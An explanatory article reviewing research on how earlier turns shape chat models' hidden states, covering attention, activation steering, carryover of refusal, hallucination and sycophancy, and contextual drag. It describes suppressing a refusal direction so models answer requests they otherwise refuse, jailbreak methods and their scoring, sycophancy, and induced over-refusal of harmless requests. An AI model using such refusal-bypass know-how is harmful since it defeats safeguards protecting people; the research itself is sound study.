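# How earlier dialogue turns shape a language model's internal states and make it hard to redirect

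## What does a language model carry from one turn to the next?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that developers have trained further to answer messages. A conversation consists of turns, each made up of a user message and the model's reply, and later replies depend on earlier ones. Suppose a user has a pilaf recipe that serves four with 300 grams of rice and asks how much rice six people need. The model answers 400 grams, but the correct amount is 450. The user then asks how much stock to make, at two grams of stock for each gram of rice, and the model answers 800 grams. The model doubled the 400 grams from its earlier reply, so its answer is wrong even though the multiplication is correct.

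### The conversation as one text

The model carried text from the first of those replies to the second. Before a model can process a dialogue, software uses a chat template to flatten it into a single sequence of tokens, the whole words or fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The template puts the messages in order and inserts marker tokens that show where each message begins and who wrote it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, states that "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". The chat models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. In many templates, the last marker opens the assistant's reply. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead.

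Templates often also have room for a system message, usually at the start, with instructions for how the model should behave throughout the conversation. The developer of an app typically writes it, and the user may never see it.

A standard chat model has no record of the dialogue except the transcript it receives with each request. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface that programs use to access Claude models is stateless by default, so the calling program sends the full conversation history every time. Some services store the transcript on a server so that programmers don't have to resend it, but the model still has to process all of it, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in such a conversation as input again. The earlier replies need not have come from the model now processing them. Anthropic notes that a developer may write past assistant messages by hand.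 Researchers use this to give a model a replayed conversation, a transcript from elsewhere presented as its own, and measure how it continues.

The history a model receives can also differ from what the user sees on screen. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (up to a million tokens for the current Claude models). Near that limit, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, chat interfaces may drop the oldest messages, or a procedure called compaction may replace earlier turns with a summary. Many models also write hidden reasoning before they answer. Recent Claude models keep the reasoning from past turns in the history by default, while the interface removes it for older ones. Two models may therefore receive different text for the same visible conversation, which can affect studies that compare them.

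### Hidden states and attention

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to every vector. The vector at one token and one layer is a hidden state. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer on the token at position i in two steps:

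x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens, and it lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

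Attention works by matching. From each token's hidden state the layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token, t, with the key of every token so far, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights:

output at t = Σ w(t,s) · v(s), over s = 1, …, t

where w(t,s) is proportional to exp( q(t) · k(s) / √n )

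and n is the length of the key vectors. When the model in the pilaf example works out the stock, a large weight on the tokens of "400" brings that figure into the calculation.

No token draws on later tokens, so its keys and values don't change once the model has computed them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes how a program can store the keys and values of past tokens and reuse them, so that each step only has to process the new token. This store, called the KV cache, has a separate part for each layer, as Hugging Face's *Caching* explains.

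The stored keys and values are closer to saved intermediate results than to a memory. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company holds them in computer memory for five minutes or an hour and then deletes them. If the user returns after that, the model recomputes the same keys and values from the same text. Any influence the conversation has on the model therefore comes from the text and would exist without the cache.

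### What a correction can reach

Now the user corrects the amount of rice to 450 grams. The keys and values at "400" were computed before that message and do not change, so only the tokens of the correction and those after it can reflect the new amount. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limit with the sentence "the old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The model computes its hidden states at "man" when "the old man" still seems to mean an elderly person, and later words cannot revise them.

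The correction can still work. New tokens can put most of their attention weight on 450 and very little on 400, and the model then gets the stock right. The architecture guarantees only that both figures remain available. Experiments are needed to find out which figure the model uses and, more broadly, whether a behaviour tends to persist once it has appeared.

Restating something can help because every token in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports that when an input is repeated back to back, accuracy at labelling individual tokens rises with each further copy, and attributes this partly to the extra processing each token gets. Similarly, when a user writes out the whole recipe again with the right amounts, the model has a complete set of new tokens whose hidden states take the correction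 into account.

Changing any earlier text forces the model to recompute everything after it, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, its programming tool. If the user replaces 400 with 450 in the first reply and asks about the stock again, no trace of the mistake remains. Rewinding to an earlier turn likewise removes all trace of the later ones. A correction added at the end, however, leaves the mistake in place and contradicts it. Similarly, on recent Claude models a developer can insert a system message midway through a conversation with the same authority as one at the start, but the hidden states of the earlier turns were computed without it.

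This restriction comes from the standard design and isn't inherent to language modelling. Song and colleagues built a variant in which half of the keys at earlier tokens keep changing as the text grows, while the values stay fixed. It predicted text better than standard attention at several model sizes.

### Directions, probes and steering

Nobody can read a concept from 4,096 numbers by eye, so researchers look for a direction, a line in the space of hidden states along which a concept varies, such as formality or whether a statement is factual. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that many concepts correspond to such lines. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare it to a well-known example of word-vector arithmetic, where the step from "queen" to "king" is about the same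 as the step from "woman" to "man".

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's hidden states. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, describe collecting hidden states from two contrasting sets of inputs and training the classifier to tell the sets apart. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain information about the concept. However, the model may not use that information, and the same direction in the hidden states may not represent the same concept thirty turns later.

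To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers push the hidden states along it and watch the output. This is activation steering. The usual way to get the direction is a difference of means:

d = (mean hidden state with the concept) − (mean hidden state without it)

h′ = h + m · d

Here h is a hidden state while the model runs, h′ is its replacement, and m is the steering strength. Suppose, in two dimensions, that two formal texts give the hidden states (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2), and two casual texts give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The difference between the means is d = (3, 1). A simple probe can score any state (x, y) as 3x + y, which gives 17 at the formal mean and 7 at the casual mean, and classify scores above 12 as formal. It classifies all four texts correctly. A new state at (2, 2) scores 8, so the probe classifies it as casual. Steering with m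 = 1 adds d to this state, moving it to (5, 3), which scores 18. With m = 0.5 it moves to (3.5, 2.5) and scores 13, just above the threshold. A negative m moves it in the casual direction.

Real cases have thousands of dimensions and noisier clouds of points. The best-known case is refusal. Arditi and colleagues took 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each template token that follows the instruction. They then selected the one resulting vector that worked best in tests on further instructions. Adding this refusal direction made models turn down innocent requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, declined, saying that the poses could strain the body. Suppressing the direction made the models answer requests that they otherwise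 refused.

Later work has shown that the single refusal direction described in 2024 is a simplification. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two of these results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for refusing from one for recognising harm, so a model may recognise a request as harmful and still comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, from safety grounds to plain inability, and found a different direction for each. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. In practice, the single direction can still be used to control refusal.

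### Three meanings of steerability

Steerability is how readily a model's behavior can be changed, and the word is used for three different tests. Suppose a model has written ten casual replies and someone now wants formal ones. The user can ask for them in a new message, the developer can ask for them in the system prompt, or a researcher with access to the model's internals can add a vector that represents formality to its hidden states. A model may respond well to one of these methods and poorly to another, and it is not always clear from a paper which one was tested.

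Definitions of steerability differ even within activation steering. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) vary the steering strength m, measure how strongly the model prefers the desired answer to a multiple-choice question over the undesired one, and fit a straight line to the results. They define steerability as the slope of that line. The definition in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) also includes how reliably steering works from one example to the next.

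Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the slope varies considerably between concepts and is steeper where the two groups of hidden states are far apart. Their best predictor divides the squared distance between the means by the total variance inside the groups. In the toy example, that is 10 divided by 4, or 2.5. Across six models and 38 datasets, its correlation with steerability was 0.76. They note that this is only a correlation, and a third factor could affect both quantities.

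There is direct evidence that results on one kind of steerability do not carry over to another. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared prompting with activation steering and found that a prompt changes the hidden states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Popular steering methods fail to reproduce this pattern, and they often work less well than prompting. Activation steering may therefore redirect a model in mid-conversation even when a user's message would not.

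### Scoring a multi-turn jailbreak

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime. A multi-turn jailbreak is an attempt to get such content over several turns, so that the key request comes after earlier dialogue. Researchers usually measure these attacks by their attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which a judge decides that the model gave the forbidden content within a stated number of turns and tries. The judge may be a person, another language model or a check against a list of refusal phrases.

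The name misleads, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, because the rate usually counts goals and not attacks. If a tester makes 50 attempts at one goal and 49 fail, that goal can still go down as a success. The number of tries then matters enormously. Where each try has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

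1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work out what this does to a feeble attack. With a 1% chance per try, 90 tries give about 60%. Published comparisons have fallen into this trap. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one in which a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and its rival, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 responses per goal in which to succeed. Its rival had one.

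The choice of judge can change the figure even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, and in 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answer was. Of the 50 replies they examined from one target model, 31 had just translated the request back into English. A better judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each actually comply on half of the goals, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are more often false alarms on one model and more often misses on the other.

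The number of turns needs to be reported because each turn lengthens the history and also gives the model another chance to produce the content. Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed ten turns and ten backtracks per conversation (a backtrack withdraws a message and tries another), ran 20 automated conversations per goal on each model, and used a language model as the judge. The judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success, so they carried out by hand the five conversations they studied closely. A success percentage from this kind of setup cannot by itself separate the effect of the history from the effect of the extra chances. The formula for independent tries cannot separate them either, because tries are not independent when the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message.

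## Does a behaviour persist once it has appeared?

Once a chat model has refused a request, the refusal becomes part of the context for its later replies, which may make another refusal more likely. Carryover is an increase in the chance of a behaviour caused by its occurrence in an earlier turn. Causation is hard to establish, since several refusals in a row may only mean that the user made several requests the model would have refused anyway.

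Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, looked for carryover in hallucination, refusal and sycophancy. They counted any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, and drew the questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They tested refusal with SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, two collections of requests that a model should mostly decline. They also tested two forms of sycophancy, which means going along with the user at the expense of accuracy. In S-neg, a user who claims expertise proposes a wrong answer, and the model is sycophantic if it agrees. In S-pos, the user proposes the right answer but claims to be usually wrong, and the model is sycophantic if it fails to confirm the answer.

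They generated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of a dataset and one of three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. To keep each conversation on topic, they sorted the dataset so that every question followed one with a similar meaning, then took each conversation's questions from a single stretch of the sorted list. Every conversation opened with a ready-made example turn, which was a refusal in the refusal datasets. A program labelled the replies by searching for the correct answer or for phrases such as "I cannot". A manual check of 900 replies found that 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

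### Conversations as a Markov chain

Each turn now has one of two states: the behaviour is present (+) or absent (−). A Markov chain describes such a sequence by the chance of moving from each state to the next. Simhi and colleagues estimated these chances by counting. If 90 of 100 refusals preceded another refusal, then P(+|+), the chance of a refusal after a refusal, is 0.90. The four chances form a table, the transition matrix:

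after +: P(+|+), P(−|+)

after −: P(+|−), P(−|−)

Their measure of carryover is the trace of this matrix, which is the sum of the two chances of staying put:

trace = P(+|+) + P(−|−)

Suppose a model refuses 70% of requests regardless of what came before. Then P(+|+) is 0.7, P(−|−) is 0.3, and the trace is 1. Any other fixed rate p gives p + (1 − p), which is also 1. A trace above 1 means that states tend to repeat, up to a maximum of 2, and a trace below 1 means that they tend to alternate. Since P(−|−) equals 1 − P(+|−), the excess over 1 has a simple meaning:

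trace − 1 = P(+|+) − P(+|−)

It is the amount by which the behaviour is more likely after a turn that had it than after a turn that did not.

The error rate after a wrong answer can mislead unless it is compared with the rate after a right one. On Natural Questions, the models' next answer was wrong 74% of the time after a wrong answer and 62% of the time after a right one. Most of the 74% therefore reflects how hard the questions are for these models, although Simhi and colleagues take it as a sign that hallucinations reinforce each other.

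On SORRY-Bench, averaged over the three models, P(+|+) was 0.90 and P(−|−) was 0.67, so the trace was 1.57. Take one conversation that has just had a refusal and another that has just had an answer. The chance of a refusal in the next turn is 0.90 in the first conversation and 0.33 in the other, a gap of 0.57. For the turn after that, the chain gives:

after a refusal: 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.33 = 0.84

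after an answer: 0.33 × 0.90 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.52

After two turns, the gap between the two conversations has shrunk to 0.32, which is 0.57 squared. After three turns it is 0.19, and both conversations approach the same long-run refusal rate of about 77%. The factor 0.57 is the matrix's second eigenvalue, which for a two-state chain always equals the trace minus 1. On TriviaQA, where the trace was 1.12, the gap starts at 0.12 and falls to about 0.01 after two turns.

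The open models' traces averaged 1.31 across the six datasets and were highest for refusal and lowest for hallucination. The same ranking appears in the geometry of the hidden states, which a later section examines. Simhi and colleagues also tested two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on four of the datasets. GPT-5's traces were 1.14 on Natural Questions, 1.02 on TriviaQA, 1.23 on S-pos and 1.05 on S-neg. Claude Opus 4.5's were, in the same order, 1.10, 1.04, 1.40 and 0.99. The researchers left out refusal because the companies' filters intercept some requests before the model can respond.

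A chain of this kind assumes that only the latest turn matters. To test this, the researchers compared the chance of a behaviour after k consecutive turns that all had it with the chance after k turns where only the earliest lacked it. The difference was largest for k = 1 and dropped sharply after that, but it was still positive for k = 2 and k = 3. Another refusal is therefore more likely after two or three refusals in a row than after just one.

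### Similar questions or carryover?

None of this yet shows that the dialogue history affected the model's later replies. The researchers placed similar questions next to each other, and a model may respond to similar questions in similar ways even if its earlier replies have no effect.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests about weapons and 10% of requests about medicine, and its history has no influence at all. Half of the conversations are about weapons and half about medicine. The chance of a refusal after a refusal is then

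(0.9² + 0.1²) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82

and the chance of an answer after an answer is also 0.82. The trace is 1.64, higher than any that Simhi and colleagues measured, with no carryover whatsoever. A refusal makes it likely that the conversation is about weapons, and so that the next request will be too. The pattern over several turns appears as well. The difference is 0.64 for the latest turn and 0.39 for the one before it, because two refusals identify the topic more reliably than one.

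If the questions in this example come in random order, the trace falls to exactly 1. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled their datasets, the traces fell to between 1.00 and 1.12. This may be because carryover disappears when a conversation lacks a coherent topic, as they conclude, or because shuffling removes the similarity between neighbouring questions. Conversations that alternated between two topics behaved much like the shuffled ones, so they leave the same ambiguity. The small excess above 1 that remains after shuffling, which was largest for S-pos, is more informative because similar neighbours cannot have produced it.

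The decisive test, which Simhi and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B, holds the question fixed and varies what came before it. They cut each dataset to 200 questions so that the same ones would recur in many conversations, and kept those that had appeared both after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it. If the history has no influence, the chance that the behaviour continues and the chance that it stays absent should again add up to 1. The published table gives the two chances separately, with labels that appear to be swapped, and the last column below gives their sum, which the swap does not affect.

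| Behaviour | Dataset | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination | TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal | SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal | Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy | S-pos | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy | S-neg | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

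All six sums are above 1, so there is some carryover. But the average excess is about 0.10, compared with 0.31 in the main experiment, so roughly two thirds of the apparent effect disappears in this test. The drop is largest for refusal. On Do-Not-Answer, a refusal in the previous turn raised the chance of another by about 5 percentage points, compared with an estimate of 59 from the main trace. The project page of Simhi and colleagues labels refusal "Strongest carryover", but in this test S-pos has the highest figure and S-neg is well above Do-Not-Answer.

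The comparison is imperfect because the main traces are averages over three models, while the fixed-question test covers only one. That probably doesn't explain the drop in refusal. If the reported spread of 0.13 on SORRY-Bench is a standard deviation across the three models, none of them can have had a trace much below 1.4. The choice of questions may also bias the result, in either direction. A question qualified only if the model's behaviour in the preceding turn varied between conversations, which favours borderline cases, where the history can matter most. But neighbours in a list of 200 questions are less alike than neighbours in a list of thousands, so the test will underestimate carryover if carryover needs a shared topic.

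As a rough check, an appendix to the same study reports how many of the repeated questions drew both kinds of reply from Llama-3.1-8B. In the conversations with similar questions, the share was 10% for SORRY-Bench, 16% for Do-Not-Answer and 33% for S-pos. The model always chose its most likely next token, so any difference in outcome for the same question must have come from the history. Still, nine out of ten repeated SORRY-Bench requests had the same outcome every time, which suggests that the request usually determines whether the model refuses. The count probably misses some of the history's influence, because a question that came up only twice had little chance to vary, and because the histories came from the same sorted list and overlapped. It also includes cases where the model moved away from its previous behaviour, which is the opposite of carryover.

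### Errors written into the history

Researchers can avoid the problem of similar questions by writing the history themselves and changing only the model's supposed replies. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a bookkeeping task. The model receives a dictionary that gives a number for each of many five-letter words. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the earlier replies with ones in which a chosen fraction of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

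The researchers scored only the latest step, so a model that added the right number to a wrong total got full marks. This rules out inherited mistakes like the one in the pilaf example. Even so, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. The history had the same number of turns in every condition, so its length cannot explain the fall. The same happened with larger models. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which each have at least hundreds of billions of parameters, were almost perfect after a correct history but got worse as the researchers added errors.

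Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning (training by reward) directed these models more toward solving the task than toward continuing the text plausibly. The software also removed the reasoning of past turns from the history, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. For models without thinking, an instruction to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the history helped.

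In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations in which the user asks a question and the assistant gives a wrong answer. This exchange repeats up to a set number of times before the model under test has to answer the same question. On 43 problems about the geometry of shapes, wrong answers attributed to the model lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 37% on average, and a wrong answer proposed by the user lowered it by 39%. The researchers also gave seven smaller open models hard science questions with four options, after putting one randomly chosen wrong option in the history ten times. Between 75% and 99% of the models' mistakes matched that option, compared with the third or so expected if the history had no influence.

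The effect extends to opinions. Nam and colleagues asked the three larger models to say yes or no to 56 controversial claims, 50 times each. The models departed from their usual answer less than 5% of the time. But when the history contained an assistant reply giving the opposite answer, they switched to it in 28% of cases, compared with 18% when the user stated that view. The models had not written those replies, so placing the text in the assistant's turn was enough to change some of their answers.

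A harmless reply can persist in the same way. Nam and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro one of its own replies to a real user's question five times, presented as its earlier answer. Across 50 new attempts at such questions, the average number of distinct replies fell from 49 to 8. It fell from 42 to 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 48 to 46 for GPT-4.1, so the effect varies a great deal between models.

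Users rarely ask the same question six times and get the same answer five times, and a transcript like that may itself make the model more likely to continue the pattern. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) estimates how often a model relies too heavily on its own earlier replies in ordinary use. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 on conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 150 of them for this problem. It flagged roughly 14% of turns, most often because GPT-5.2 stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user had corrected it or added new requirements. The figure depends on another model's judgement, although the researchers confirmed a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

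### Contextual drag

Reasoning before answering does not protect models in general, so the problem may also matter for newer and more expensive systems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models, and most did worse when the prompt included a failed attempt. Each model attempted a set of problems from scratch, then again with one or two incorrect draft solutions provided. The researchers told it to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and write a new solution if necessary.

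One of the largest drops was on AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. GPT-OSS-20B solved 51.9% of the selected problems from scratch, but only 17.5% with one failed draft in the prompt. The share it solved at least once in five tries fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. These figures rest on only 10 of the 30 problems, which Cheng and colleagues chose because strong open models solved them only some of the time. Other models had written the drafts, so this result shows the effect of having a failed attempt in the prompt, rather than GPT-OSS-20B repeating its own mistake. Frontier models' scores fell much less. On the same problems, GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 100% to 95%, and Gemini 3 Pro's score did not change.

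The new solutions also resembled the failed ones. Cheng and colleagues measured this on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet, and measured the distance between two trees as the fewest changes needed to turn one into the other. With the numbers 6, 2, 5 and 1, a failed draft might be (6 + 2) × (5 − 1), which makes 32. The correct solution (6 − 2) × (5 + 1) is two changes away, because it swaps the plus and the minus. Models that had seen a failed draft produced solutions closer to it than models that started from scratch did. This remained true when the researchers removed an instruction allowing models to reuse sound ideas from the draft.

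Resemblance isn't bad in itself, as the example shows, and a model that has been told, or has itself identified, that a draft is wrong could use it to get closer to the answer, but scores often still suffered. When the prompt stated repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect, GPT-OSS-20B still scored only 17.5% on AIME24. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 66.2% to 25.0%, lower than the 43.8% it scored when the draft wasn't labelled wrong. Nemotron-32B recovered most of its loss, and on a general-knowledge test most models did better with the labelled draft than from scratch. In cases where a model had itself identified the draft as wrong, the Nemotron models did as well as from scratch or better on most tests, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its original score on the mathematics problems.

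Sinha and colleagues found that thinking models were unaffected by errors in the history. A difference between the tasks could explain the apparent conflict with these results. In the bookkeeping task, the models could ignore their earlier answers, and their reasoning shows that they did. Cheng and colleagues required their models to work through the failed draft, so its steps became part of the reasoning that led to the new answer.

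A model's own attempts can have the same effect. In another experiment, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly wrote a new solution after receiving its previous one as the draft, and its accuracy declined from round to round. When it instead wrote separate solutions from scratch and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of solutions.

Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. Its accuracy on AIME24 with a failed draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had reached without one. On the following year's problems, accuracy rose by only two points. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts.

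### Conversational inertia in agents

An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result. Its history fills with its own actions, many in the same format, and it can imitate these as if they were worked examples. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this tendency conversational inertia in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*.

Wan and colleagues found attention patterns consistent with an agent copying its earlier replies as a template. When an agent wrote the tenth token of a new reply, for example, it put unusually large weights on tokens around the tenth position of its earlier replies. As the history grew, the share of attention on the agent's earlier replies rose steadily, while the share on the user's messages stayed about the same, even though both kinds of text were accumulating. The measurements average over all the attention heads (parallel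 attention units) in the final layer, and Wan and colleagues state that these measurements do not prove that the pattern causes poor performance.

To separate the effect of the history from that of the situation, the researchers had the model choose two actions from the same point in its task, one after reading the full history and one after reading only the recent part. They then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action based on the shorter history whenever the two differed, without telling it which action worked better. Its average score with the full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0 across eight environments, including mazes, online shopping and puzzles. Its extra attention to matching positions also fell, by more than its attention to earlier replies in general. The same training barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's score with the full history, which went from 48.3 to 47.9.

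Before this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 64.9 with only the last six rounds in its context and 54.4 with its full history. These scores cover whole runs, and agents soon reach different states, so the scores are weaker evidence of inertia than a comparison within one state. Longer histories also contain useful information. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, did better with the full history on household tasks (62.0 versus 52.5) and online shopping (45.5 versus 37.8).

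A maze experiment shows more directly how a habit can outlast the text that started it. Wan and colleagues placed agents at the same point in the same maze and varied only the four moves in their history. One history led efficiently to that point (left, left, up, up), and the other wasted its moves (right, left, right, left). Agents with the wasteful history did far worse over the next 60 steps. An agent that saw only its last six rounds scored 3.1 after this start. The four original moves soon dropped out of view, but by then the agent's own repetitions had replaced them. Another agent repeatedly let its history grow to 12 rounds and then cleared all but the latest one. It scored 32.8 from the same start, because each clearing removed the repetitions along with the original moves.

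## Is the model caught in a region of its hidden-state space?

Wan and colleagues explain the maze agents' repeated moves as imitation of earlier text. Simhi and colleagues offer an explanation based on hidden states, and call it a geometric trap. A model's hidden states point in one direction when it refuses and in another when it answers. If the two directions are far apart, the hidden states must turn a long way before the model's behaviour changes, and according to this account they often stop partway.

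### Measuring the angle and the turn

Simhi and colleagues used the same 20-turn conversations as for their work on carryover. From every reply they took the hidden state at the first token of the answer, at a layer 85% of the way through the model. They split these states at random into two halves. In one half they computed the mean state for replies with the behaviour, h₊, and the mean for replies without it, h₋. Two such vectors define a plane, and the Gram-Schmidt procedure gives the plane two perpendicular axes of length one:

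B₁ = h₋ / |h₋|

B₂ = r / |r|, where r = h₊ − (h₊ · B₁) B₁

The first axis points along the mean state without the behaviour. The second points along what remains of h₊ after subtracting its component along the first axis. Each hidden state in the other half of the data then reduces to two coordinates, h · B₁ and h · B₂. The separation angle is the angle between the two means.

Next, the researchers collected all the pairs of consecutive turns in which the model switched, for example from answering to refusing. They looked for the single rotation that best carries the earlier states (x₁, x₂) onto the later ones (y₁, y₂):

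rotation = the angle whose tangent is Σ(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) / Σ(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)

This is an average of the turns in the individual pairs, with longer vectors weighted more heavily. Dividing it by the separation angle gives 1 for a complete turn from one mean direction to the other. Simhi and colleagues interpret an incomplete turn, with a value below 1, as a remnant of the previous behaviour.

Suppose hidden states had only three entries, with means h₋ = (5, 0, 0) for answers and h₊ = (5, 3, 4) for refusals. Then B₁ is (1, 0, 0) and B₂ is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The means have coordinates (5, 0) and (5, 5) along B₁ and B₂, so the separation angle is 45 degrees. A model answers one request with the state (5, 0, 0) and refuses the next with the state (6, 2.4, 3.2). The second state has coordinates (6, 4), which is 33.7 degrees from the first. The model has refused, but its state has rotated by only 33.7/45, or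 75%, of the separation angle.

The model computes a separate state at the first token of each answer, and the rotation is calculated afterward by comparing two of these states. The word "turning" can mislead, because no vector travels from one answer to the next.

### Angles, rotations and the correlation with carryover

Refusal had the widest separation angles, from 34 to 67 degrees depending on the model and dataset, compared with 15 to 28 degrees for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. The average rotation from one turn to the next was 0.03 of the separation angle when the behaviour stayed the same and 0.77 when it changed.

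The table gives averages over the three open models. The rotations are also averaged over both directions of switching. The trace is the measure of persistence from the Markov chain, and a value of 1 means no persistence.

| Dataset | Trace | Angle | Angle, shuffled questions | Rotation | Rotation, shuffled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (hallucination) | 1.13 | 10.9° | 9.6° | 0.67 | 0.79 |
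| TriviaQA (hallucination) | 1.12 | 11.1° | 11.1° | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| SORRY-Bench (refusal) | 1.57 | 51.9° | 52.9° | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Do-Not-Answer (refusal) | 1.59 | 42.3° | 41.1° | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| S-pos (sycophancy) | 1.33 | 21.6° | 21.1° | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| S-neg (sycophancy) | 1.14 | 24.8° | 25.9° | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Wider angles went with higher traces. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.78. It was about the same in conversations of 10 turns (0.78) and 15 turns (0.82). The main result used the layer at 85% of the model's depth, where the correlation was highest, but it was also above 0.60 at 30%, 50% and 100%.

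### Does a wide angle hold the model in place?

The correlation is less informative than it would seem from 18 points, because the points cluster by behaviour. Hallucination is low on both measures and refusal is high on both. Within each behaviour the relationship disappears. In the averages on Simhi and colleagues' project page, the dataset with the wider angle has the slightly lower trace for all three behaviours, although the two hallucination datasets are practically tied. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the ranking of three behaviours, and two unrelated rankings of three things would match by chance one time in six. The reported p-value, below 0.0002, treats the 18 points as independent.

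The angle may also partly reflect how replies begin, since the researchers took the hidden state at the first answer token. Refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", whereas answers to varied requests open in many ways. Right and wrong answers to a trivia question, however, both tend to begin with a name or a number. Refusal could therefore show a wide angle simply because its first words are distinctive.

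Shuffling the questions is a stronger test. It removed most of the persistence but left the separation angles almost unchanged, so a wide angle alone doesn't keep a model in its current behaviour. Simhi and colleagues accept this result and suggest that an incoherent context weakens the influence of earlier hidden states on later ones. If so, the geometry no longer explains the persistence, and something else has to explain why earlier states matter in one conversation and not in another. Much of the lost persistence may have come from the similarity of neighbouring questions, as the fixed-question test suggested.

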